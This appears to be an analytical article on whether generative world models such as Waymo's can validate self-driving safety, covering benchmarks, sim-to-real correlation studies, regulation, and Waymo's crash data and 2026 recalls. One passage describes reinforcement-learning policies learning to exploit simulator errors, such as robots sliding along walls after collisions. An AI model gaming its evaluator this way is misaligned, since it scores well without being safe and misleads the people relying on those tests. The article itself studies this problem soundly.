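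Besnier and colleagues at the AI lab of Valeo, a car-parts maker, make the strongest case for training on driving data alone. They trained a series of video generators on up to 5,500 hours of front-camera footage from 28 countries. They trained the two largest further on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and had them generate 2.5 seconds of video from a single frame. They scored individual frames by FID and video by FVD, and lower scores are better on both.

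Vista scored 6.9 on FID and 89.4 on FVD. GEM, a later driving model, scored 10.5 and 158.5. Valeo's nine-billion-parameter model scored 2.7 and 25.5, and its one-billion-parameter model did nearly as well, with 3.1 and 28.5.

The comparison doesn't show that general pretraining is useless. Besnier and colleagues used about three times as much driving data as Vista and GEM. They also retrained their whole network on nuScenes, whereas the developers of Vista and GEM adjusted only a small part of theirs. Valeo's models compress video with an encoder from Wan 2.1, a general video model, so Valeo trained only the generator from scratch.

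Besnier and colleagues also measured how the error on footage kept out of training falls as the network grows:

L = 0.0595 + 0.1041 × N^(−0.2125)

Here L is the error in estimating the direction from noise to real video, and N is the number of parameters in millions. With the same amount of training, the formula gives an error of 0.083 for a network with 1.1 billion parameters and 0.075 for one with nine billion. The actual error of the nine-billion-parameter network was 0.078. A company with only road recordings can therefore still improve its simulator by enlarging the network, although an eightfold increase removes only about a tenth of the error.

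When the researchers cut a smaller network's training footage from 5,500 hours to 55 and repeated the remaining clips about 200 times, the error rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. Ordinary driving is evidently so repetitive that a small network can learn almost as much from 1% of the footage as from all of it. But the test footage came from the same source as the training footage, so a network could do well on the test without being able to generate something as unusual as an elephant. General video should help most with the rare scenes that such tests leave out.

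### Twelve models trained on the same clips

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *VehDyn*. They used CARLA to draw the pictures and CarSim to calculate how a car's tyres, suspension and body would respond. They recorded the exact motion in 10,080 combinations of vehicle, speed, manoeuvre, road grip, street and sunlight. They then trained 11 video models further on these clips and tested a twelfth without further training.

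Three general models, LTX-Video 2.5, SkyReels and Wan 2.2, took the first three places for visual quality, and the four driving models took the last four. DrivingWorld, a driving model, ranked first for realistic vehicle motion but ninth for visual quality. The other driving models ranked fourth, eighth and eleventh for motion, while the general models ranged from third to twelfth. Wang and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how good a video looked and how accurately the car moved.

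DrivingWorld's win is less impressive because the driving models received the car's path as an input, while the others had only a starting picture and a caption. If the path already shows a car taking longer to stop on a wet road, the model only has to follow it. The groups also don't separate models by origin, since Vista is in the driving group but was developed from Stable Video Diffusion.

One comparison in the study isolates the effect of extra driving data on a general model. The researchers tested NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano before and after training it on their clips. Its typical error in forward speed fell from 4.4 to 1.9 metres per second, but its sideways error rose from 1.3 to 1.8. Its combined score improved by 0.095 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

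*DriveLaW* (2025) reports a similar benefit for planning. A driving policy built on a video generator scored 3.2 points higher when the generator was trained on driving footage, reaching about 89 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a test in which other traffic doesn't react. Rahimi and colleagues taught a general model movement separately, training it first to predict traffic as simplified moving outlines and then to turn those outlines into realistic video. Their version of LTX outperformed the open models they compared it with.

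Together, these results suggest that general video mainly improves appearance, while driving data improves movement and control, so Waymo's use of both is sensible. None of these studies included the experiment that would show how much Genie 3 contributes. It would involve training the same network on the same driving data twice, once starting from a general model and once from scratch, and then testing how well each version generates things that the driving data lacks. Waymo is well placed to do this but has published no such result.

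### Why a convincing elephant may still be wrong

A picture of an elephant doesn't show how large or how far away the animal is. A calf 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 10 metres fills the same part of the image as a 3-metre adult at 20 metres. If both cross the picture at the same rate, the adult is walking twice as fast. A real lidar would measure the distance. A generator has to estimate it, and either distance can look right in the camera view. The difference matters because a car that needs 15 metres to stop would hit an elephant 10 metres away but not one 20 metres away.

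The strength of the laser's reflection is another problem. Automotive lidars generally use infrared light, while ordinary video records visible colours, so wildlife footage doesn't show how well dry or muddy elephant skin reflects a laser. For this reason, Kong and colleagues list surface material among the inputs developers can give a generator. Waymo's recordings show how its lidar responds to cars, people and buildings, but probably not to elephants. Its model may give the elephant the reflections of something similar in shape or colour, such as a grey lorry. If real skin reflects less, the actual sensor would miss points at long range that the simulator still shows.

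Movement can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Wang and colleagues tested this for cars with a basic limit on grip:

√(a² + b²) ≤ μg

Here a is the forward or backward acceleration, b is the sideways acceleration, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs at least 14 metres to stop when μ is 0.8, and at least 29 metres when μ is 0.4. A video of the car stopping in 14 metres on the more slippery road might look natural, even though the stop is physically impossible.

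The original CarSim clips stayed within the limit in 90% of the frames tested. They should have scored 100%, so measuring motion from video introduces some error. The best model scored 74%, DrivingWorld 69% and the worst 39%. These models had trained on thousands of examples of cars braking and changing lanes. An elephant's weight, gait and reaction to a car are much less familiar, and nobody has published a comparable test for them.

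These errors matter more for some tests than for others. Waymo's simulated elephant could show whether the Waymo Driver tries to avoid a large, unfamiliar object. It is much weaker evidence about how far away the car would detect a real elephant, or whether it would predict the animal's next step.

### What each company's business lets outsiders check

Waymo's position depends on its access to Genie 3, a sister company's model that rivals can't download. Waymo can build on it without publishing how it works. Outsiders can try later versions of Genie through Google, but they can't give Waymo's simulator a recording and measure the lidar it generates. They can judge Waymo's cars by their record on the road, but their only evidence about the simulator's quality is clips that Waymo chose.

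NVIDIA has more to gain from openness because it sells the processors that such models run on. OmniDreams needs a powerful processor even for a single camera, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports all its speeds on NVIDIA hardware. The company also released FlashDreams, free software that speeds up this kind of model. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that two models built on Wan ran up to 1.95 and 2.49 times faster. NVIDIA can also profit from other companies' driving software. It has invested in Wayve, according to NVIDIA's *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI*.

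Open weights let researchers run tests that NVIDIA doesn't control. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, including one they call Cosmos-Dreams. It appears to be OmniDreams, because they cite the OmniDreams paper for it. The model ranked fifth for visual quality but only tenth for motion, and it was at a disadvantage because it received no scene layout. Other researchers can repeat the test with a layout once Wang and colleagues release their clips, but nobody outside Waymo can run such a test on the Waymo World Model.

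Valeo's researchers have also released their code and trained models. NATIX, the company that supplied their footage, has published the first 100 hours and plans to release more than 2,000.

According to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve sells its driving software to carmakers, including Nissan. These customers have to trust the software before they put it in their cars, which gives Wayve a reason to seek outside evidence, as in its project with the University of Warwick. Carmakers may also see test results that the public doesn't.

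Tesla and Baidu build simulators mainly for their own vehicles and have less need to persuade others that the simulators are accurate. XPENG also started with its own cars, but it now hopes to earn money from other companies' robots and boats, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026), which may give XPENG a reason to publish more. The company has described X-World's design in detail and, Gasgoo reports, has also published the methods behind the faster version. Outsiders can copy those ideas, but they can't check XPENG's results without the trained model.

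Even full access wouldn't settle whether a simulator is good enough for safety testing. According to an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Waymo could still allow a useful check without giving away Genie 3. It already publishes real drives in the Waymo Open Dataset. If it also published simulated versions of drives kept out of the simulator's training, other researchers could compare the simulated and real lidar distances point by point.

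## Can a generated world show how a car would behave on a real road?

Comparing lidar distances point by point would show whether Waymo's simulator measures a street correctly, but not whether a car drives the same way in the simulator as on a real road. Researchers have studied driving behavior in other simulators, with methods that range from scoring the simulated images to running the same software in simulation and in real vehicles.

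### What picture scores leave out

Most papers on driving world models report Fréchet video distance (FVD). To calculate it, researchers feed real and generated clips into a network that has learned to recognise actions in video. The network turns each clip into a row of numbers, called features, and the formula compares the two sets of rows:

FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated clips, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, FVD is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real clips average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones average 12 with a standard deviation of 2, FVD is 4 + 1 = 5.

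The FVD formula doesn't pair generated clips with real ones, so a simulator that produced the right mix of clips would have a perfect FVD even if it matched every clip to the wrong instructions.

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo and Google DeepMind, shows how badly Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares generated video with real clips, can mislead. The researchers built a video generator that takes a road map, boxes for other road users, the car's path, the weather and the angle of the sun. When they removed the boxes, vehicles appeared in the wrong places, yet FVD improved slightly, from 39.9 to 39.0. When they kept the boxes and asked for night, the pictures looked about as realistic as before, but FVD rose to 493 because night driving was rare in the real clips used for comparison.

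The score also depends heavily on the test clips. Vista's FVD is 89 on nuScenes but 393 and 676 on two newer datasets. Even scores on the same dataset may not be comparable, because the models' resolutions differ. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists nuScenes scores from 15 to 452 for models with resolutions from 128 by 192 to 576 by 1,024 pixels.

### Following the path and the laws of motion

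The newer sets of clips come from *DrivingGen*, a benchmark published in January 2026. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 video models: seven general ones, two made for robotics and other physical tasks, and five made for driving. Each of the 400 test samples has a front-camera picture and a description of what happens next. Half come from internet video, chosen to include plenty of snow, fog and darkness. The other half come from five driving datasets and also include the path the car should follow.

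Every model generated 100 frames per sample. Zhou and colleagues used software to estimate the car's motion from each video, then scored that motion as well as the pictures. One score penalises jerky acceleration and sharp bends. It also penalises cars that hardly move, so that a model can't score well by generating a parked car. Other scores measure whether vehicles keep their appearance, whether they vanish without cause, and how far the car strays from the requested path.

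No model had both the best pictures and the best motion. Cosmos-Predict2 had the best FVD on the internet clips but ranked eighth overall. CogVideoX had the third-best FVD but ranked twelfth, partly because its cars moved unrealistically. Kling 2.1, a commercial general model, ranked first overall with the sixth-best FVD.

Vista followed the requested path most closely, with an average error of 19.7, presumably in metres. Kling's error was 30.0, but general models like Kling can't take a path as input, so they had to infer the car's speed from the picture and description. Blurred or unstable video also makes the car's motion harder for software to estimate, so some of the measured error may come from the estimate rather than the car's path.

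*DrivingGen* is a limited test of a safety simulator. It covers only one camera, and no driving policy responds to the video. Its motion score rewards comfort, so a realistic emergency stop would lose points for hard braking.

### Does driving software react as it would to real video?

A more useful check is to give the generated video to the software that will drive in it. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) did this with perception networks trained on real recordings. The best of six world models scored 33% on a standard measure of 3D object detection, compared with an empirical maximum of 45%, presumably the score on real video. The best score for tracking objects over time was 15%, compared with a maximum of 36%.

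More realistic video didn't always improve detection. The detector scored 22% on both OpenDWM's and MagicDrive's video, even though OpenDWM's lower FVD (90, compared with 222) should mean that its video looks far more like real driving. If a detector misses a cyclist in generated video that it would have detected on the road, the simulator records a crash that would never have happened.

Wang and colleagues tested a driving policy in a similar way. They had it produce ten possible paths from a real clip and ten from a generated clip with the same layout, and measured how far apart the two sets were. They then shuffled the 20 paths into random groups 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced groups as far apart as the original sets, the policy was probably reacting to a difference between the clips.

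The test showed no significant difference in 69.6% of scenes. A perfect generator would reach about 95%, because the test raises a false alarm in one scene out of 20. Even the generator without boxes, which put traffic in the wrong places, reached 55.3%, since many driving decisions don't depend on where the other cars are. The complete generator therefore closed only about a third of the gap between that generator and a perfect one. Its clips were short and only 128 pixels wide, so a recent model might do much better.

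In these tests, the policy's choices had no effect on the video. When Liang and colleagues ran policies in closed loop, those that had scored 71% to 79% in open-loop tests completed only 7% to 14% of their routes before crashing, leaving the road or running out of time.

The failures in *WorldLens* may come partly from the driving policies, though the researchers largely blame the world models. The tests used two older policies, UniAD and VAD, which do badly in other simulators too. *LaWanle* (2026) cites crash tests in scenes rebuilt from real recordings, where UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%. Without closed-loop results from a real road, nobody can tell how many of the failures the simulator caused.

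### One policy on six benchmarks

A simulator can misjudge how often a policy crashes and still identify the safer of two policies. That may be enough for a company choosing between software versions, so most studies test whether a simulator ranks policies correctly.

Many tests of generated worlds compare them only with other simulators. NVIDIA's test of OmniDreams, for example, used a reconstruction instead of a real road. For a release in November 2026, KE:SAI ran its small camera-based policy, the one that beat Alpamayo 1.5, on six driving benchmarks without changing the weights. On each benchmark, it did about as well as the best published policy that was also trained by imitating human drivers and not tuned for that benchmark.

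Earlier policies with fully public code and data worked on only one benchmark or needed separate weights for each. A policy can do well in one simulator by learning its quirks, but that is much harder in six. KE:SAI also trained the policy to avoid two common shortcuts. Most driving is steady, so a network given the car's speed can predict the next few seconds by keeping that speed constant, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A network given points along the route may steer towards them even when they lie off the road. KE:SAI therefore trained the network to interpret the camera images first, then added the speed and finally the route points.

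The result is also repeatable. *Lao Siji* (2026) ran an earlier version of KE:SAI's software in its own test setup and almost exactly reproduced the published results for individual scenes. But several simulators can share a fault. In the AlpaSim tests, the other vehicles replay a recording, so even perfect repeatability wouldn't show how real drivers respond.

Some scores partly measure the test setup. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 routes in CARLA, and finds that the benchmark's controller steers towards points on the route and can override the policy under test. KE:SAI reports in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) that it now has a research vehicle for real-world tests. Running several policies on that vehicle and in all six benchmarks would show which benchmark predicts real driving best.

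### Robot policies in DeepMind's Veo

Robotics has better evidence, because a robot arm can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Google DeepMind that used Veo 2, a different video model from Genie 3. The researchers trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it could generate what four cameras would show, given a starting picture and a series of arm positions.

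Researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They tested each version on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in Veo and on the real robot. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The project used more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests.

To measure how well the two rankings agreed, the researchers used a score called mean maximum rank violation:

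MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of policies, R is a policy's real success rate, and v is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two. Each of those two has a violation of 0.1 and the third has none, so MMRV is about 0.07. Swapping the second and third instead would give 0.2. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that errors are weighted this way because confusing two policies of nearly equal quality does less harm than confusing a good one with a bad one.

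Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones. But the predictions were consistently too low, so they couldn't replace measured success rates.

Choromanski and colleagues then changed the scenes, which is closer to what Waymo does with its elephant. They edited the starting picture to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and built matching scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that soft toys would lower the success rate least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and MMRV was 0.06. Different policies were harder to tell apart on unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly.

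The researchers also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another scene, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same when they recreated both scenes with props. This is good evidence that a generated world can reveal real faults, though it doesn't show how many faults Veo missed.

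Other robot studies mostly agree that world models rank policies much as real tests do, but they differ on whether simulated scores are too high or too low. In *RoboWorld* (2026), eight policies' scores in a world model had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard, and adding more varied tasks and settings improved the match. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, but its simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a generated test will underestimate real performance.

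A simulator may need tuning before its results match real-world tests. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment by Kadian and colleagues, who tested nine navigation policies on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a simulator using a scan of that laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.18, and the simulator ranked nine pairs of policies in the wrong order, a quarter of all pairs. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

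Driving is harder to test than any of these tasks. Eighty attempts are enough to judge a robot that fails a third of the time, but two good driving policies might both pass thousands of tests. Other drivers also react to the car, unlike the grapes in the robot tests.

### Comparisons with real cars

The closest published equivalent for cars comes from Xiaomi. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), released in November, describes a model that generates up to seven camera views and uses splatting to keep the recorded parts of a scene in place. The company tested six versions of its driving policy in the simulator and in real vehicles. The versions ranked the same in both settings on the two faults reported, dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and late braking (−0.84). The paper doesn't explain the minus signs, which probably mean that one test scored good driving while the other counted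 faults.

This is more than Wayve has published for GAIA-3, and it directly compares a generated world with the road. But it covers only six versions, and by a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.88 among six points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.99. If each version was better than the last, almost any reasonable simulator would rank them correctly. Xiaomi gives these two faults as examples and doesn't say how many tests it ran or whether the rankings matched for other faults.

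Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, take a different approach. Instead of asking whether a simulator can replace road tests, these NVIDIA researchers use it to get more information from a limited number of them. They start with scenes that have both a real result, F, and a simulated one, G. They then add many scenes with only a simulated result, G′, and estimate the real average as:

average of (F − βG) + average of βG′

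The number β sets how much weight the simulator gets. If the simulator always makes gaps between cars two metres too large, the error appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels out. What matters is whether simulated results rise and fall with the real ones. With n paired scenes, k simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate shrinks to this fraction of its original value:

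1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

Luo and colleagues had 138 real drives through junctions and 781 additional simulated ones. The correlation between simulation and reality for the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995, so the formula gives about 0.16. In practice, the 138 paired drives gave as precise an estimate as 807 road drives alone would have. The method made almost no difference when the researchers tried it on a four-legged robot whose simulator had a correlation of only 0.07.

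The high correlation for cars has two caveats. The simulator was a reconstruction, and the same policy drove in both the recording and the simulation, so the simulated car probably stayed near the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. The method also estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues say it may not capture rare, severe failures, which are the main reason for building a generative simulator.

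Waymo has published no comparison of this kind for the Waymo World Model. The company could make one, since it has the simulator and a large fleet of cars running successive versions of the same software.

### Three objections to generated tests

**Objects appear and vanish.** *DrivingGen* used a vision-language model to check for road users that disappeared without moving out of view or behind something. It found at least one in about 18% of Vista's internet-based clips and 6% of Kling's. In one robot test of Veo, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

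When the world model generates an object that shouldn't be there, the driving policy brakes unnecessarily. This mostly wastes time, because an engineer who watches the video can see why the car braked. A pedestrian who vanishes just before the car arrives is a more dangerous error, because the run counts as a pass and nobody has a reason to watch the video.

Developers can argue that a scene layout solves much of this problem. A program that tracks positions separately, as AlpaSim does, records a collision even when the picture shows an empty road, so the error can be noticed. This doesn't help with models that generate people's movements themselves, so their developers would need to check a sample of successful runs as carefully as the failures.

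**The training video contains few crashes.** A model trained on video in which other drivers nearly always brake in time may generate drivers who always do. *GenieDrive* (2025), a research model unrelated to DeepMind's Genie 3, cites unbalanced driving video as a cause of physically inconsistent predictions. In Wayve's demonstration of GAIA-2, the oncoming vehicle swerved out of the way.

Xiaomi's researchers created the missing data themselves. They used the CARLA simulator to make the car drive badly in some clips and to send another vehicle into its path in others. They also used a video generator to add hazards, such as bad weather or objects on the road, to 10,000 real clips. They checked the prompts for plausible reaction times and braking distances, and people reviewed the finished videos. In one of KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger described a similar result for three research models,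 which followed unusual driving commands better after training on a mixture of real and simulated driving.

Such data can teach a model what a collision looks like, but not how often real drivers fail to brake. Too many crashes in the training data could make the simulated traffic more dangerous than real traffic. Simulations can already err in this direction. People who faulted BirdDreams most often complained that other vehicles failed to react.

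**A policy can learn to exploit the simulator.** In reinforcement learning, a way of driving can score well because the simulator is wrong about it rather than because it is safe. Longer training makes the policy more likely to find these errors. In the navigation experiment by Kadian and colleagues, the simulator let robots slide along walls after hitting them, and policies learned to exploit this.

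*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it implies that one policy is better than another when the opposite is true in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a "safe horizon", a length of simulation within which a weaker form of the problem can't occur.

Simulation can still be useful, because the proof shows only that such errors exist, not that they will be large or that a particular policy will find one. Developers can keep rollouts short, test a policy in a different simulator from the one that trained it, and retrain the world model on the policy's new behaviour. They can also test with unfamiliar hazards. In the same series of talks, Geiger described 100 pairs of CARLA routes with new objects and situations. Leading policies had memorised how to avoid the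 familiar obstacles and ignored some of the new ones.

### A worked example: ten thousand clean runs

Even a simulator with none of these faults could supply only part of a safety estimate. A car's crash risk is a sum over all the scenarios it meets:

R = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here f is how often a scenario occurs, and p is the chance of a crash each time it does. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Times per million miles | Chance of a crash each time | Crashes per million miles |
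|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-in | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Wrong-way driver in the car's lane | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The total is 0.007 crashes per million miles, or one every 143 million miles. The rarest scenario contributes more than the other two together.

A world model can help engineers estimate p. They can generate a wrong-way driver as often as they like, but this doesn't tell them how often one appears on real roads. If the true frequency were 0.6 per million miles instead of 0.2, the total would more than double, to 0.015, but the simulated runs would be the same. The table also omits any scenario that nobody has thought of.

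Suppose the engineers run 10,000 simulations of the wrong-way driver without a crash. If the simulator were accurate, they could be 95% confident that p was below about 3 in 10,000. Wrong-way drivers would then add at most 0.00006 crashes per million miles.

But suppose every wrong-way driver in the simulator returns to the correct side of the road in time, while 10% of real ones keep coming, and the car hits a fifth of those. The true value of p is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, as in the table. The real contribution is 67 times the limit the engineers calculated. Running a million simulations would widen the gap, because the calculated limit would fall to 3 in a million while the true risk stayed the same.

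A small amount of road data would probably expose the mistake. At 0.2 encounters per million miles, a fleet that drove 200 million miles would meet about 40 wrong-way drivers. If 10% of wrong-way drivers keep coming, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of the 40 would. The engineers would learn more about how wrong-way drivers behave from those 40 encounters than from the 10,000 simulations. After correcting the simulator, they could use it to test how the car copes with drivers who don't move back.

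### What regulators ask for

Guidelines from WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations, call for assessing automated driving through a combination of simulated tests, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring of cars after their release. The frequencies in the risk calculation have to come from real roads, so passing simulated tests alone couldn't satisfy these guidelines.

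Before simulated results count, the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible. The guidelines consider five properties:

- capability, or what the simulator can represent and where its limits lie
- accuracy, or how closely its results match measured data
- correctness, or whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability, including the training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose, or whether it suits the particular test.

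The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles include a similar assessment. A manufacturer must state which situations its validation covers, compare simulated results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The approval authority can examine the evidence and run its own tests.

These requirements are hard to apply to generative models. An engineer can check the equations in a conventional vehicle simulator, but a video model has no equation for braking distance. Retraining may change the model's behaviour in every kind of scene, so a manufacturer would have to repeat much of the validation for each new version. Waymo would also find it hard to include its most striking scenes in the simulator's defined scope. It could stage cut-ins on a track to validate the simulator for them, but it has no practical way to stage a tornado.

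These rules were still changing in 2026. In January, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles approved a draft global regulation for automated driving systems and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. Under the UN agreement that European countries and Japan follow, a new regulation takes effect at least six months after governments are formally notified, so this one could not take effect before the end of the year even if the forum approved it in June.

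The United States doesn't belong to that agreement. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires Waymo to prove that its simulator is credible before relying on it.

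## Have Waymo's cars become better at rare events?

Waymo's crash statistics are good evidence that its cars crash much less often than people do, but they provide little evidence about rare events. Waymo's latest release covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison leaves out freeways, where much of the company's trouble in 2026 occurred.

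Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same counties. It takes the human crashes from police reports and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported, but it doesn't adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. It counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

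Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with a reported injury. Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also down by 82%, and crashes with a serious or fatal injury by 95%. The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
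| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Head-on crashes are a useful category to check because wrong-way drivers can cause them. Waymo had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, and human drivers would have had 13, but the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

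The 95% figure for serious crashes rests on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected. Waymo calculates the uncertainty in a crash rate with an exact Poisson method, which gives these 95% limits for a count of k crashes:

lower = ½ χ²(0.025; 2k)

upper = ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

Here χ² is the value below which the stated share of a chi-squared distribution lies, and the number after the semicolon is its degrees of freedom. For three crashes, the limits are 0.6 and 8.8. If the human rate is exactly right, the true reduction is therefore between 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is narrower, from 79% to 85%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms the injury. With so few crashes, counting one that was left out for lack of a report would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

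The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, has independently checked how often Waymo's cars crash. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles, in which the researchers found 64 crashes serious enough for police to record. According to Webull, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo's cars had driven too few miles there for the difference to mean much.

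### Why the averages hide rare events

Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes has grown since the company announced its world model in February. Waymo put it at 92% for the 170 million miles to the end of 2025. In June, Waymo (2026) put it at 94% for 220 million miles, and the figure is now 95%. The rounded percentages are consistent with the same three crashes in all three releases, divided by more miles each time. At the 2025 rate, another 101 million miles would bring 1.8 serious crashes on average, with a 17% chance of none. The reduction could therefore have grown in the first half of 2026 without better simulation or any other improvement to the software.

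Improvement at rare events would be even harder to detect. Suppose a hazard appears once in ten million miles, so the fleet has met it about 27 times. If the cars used to injure someone in a fifth of those encounters, and a better simulator reduced this to none, it would prevent about five injury crashes. Chance alone can move a count of 183 by about 27 in either direction, so nobody could detect the improvement in the total.

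Waymo doesn't yet compare fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles. It also pools the data from all its software versions, so readers can't tell from the figures whether a version trained with the new simulator drives better than the one before. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't appear in the crash statistics. The best public record of such failures is the recall reports that Waymo files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

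### Spring 2026: floods and roadworks

On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May.

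Waymo's immediate fix was to keep its cars away from places likely to flood, using weather rules and map changes. This lowers the risk of meeting a flood but doesn't improve how a car handles one. The final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway* mentions another car that was stranded in floodwater in Atlanta for close to an hour. This apparently happened in May. If so, the new restrictions hadn't kept every car out of floodwater.

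The second recall concerned freeway construction. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of it.

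Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the first version of its recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised improvements without describing them in any detail. The amended version of 2 July describes new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car in that position. It began installing the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

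### November 2026: freeways, hand signals and more floods

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A day later, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on to the shoulder.

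California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite Waymo's earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the cars hit nothing. It then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

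Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive in them. Waymo had no software fix for this, and at the end of the month it was still keeping its cars off freeways. The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed that fault with a software update before it filed the recall.

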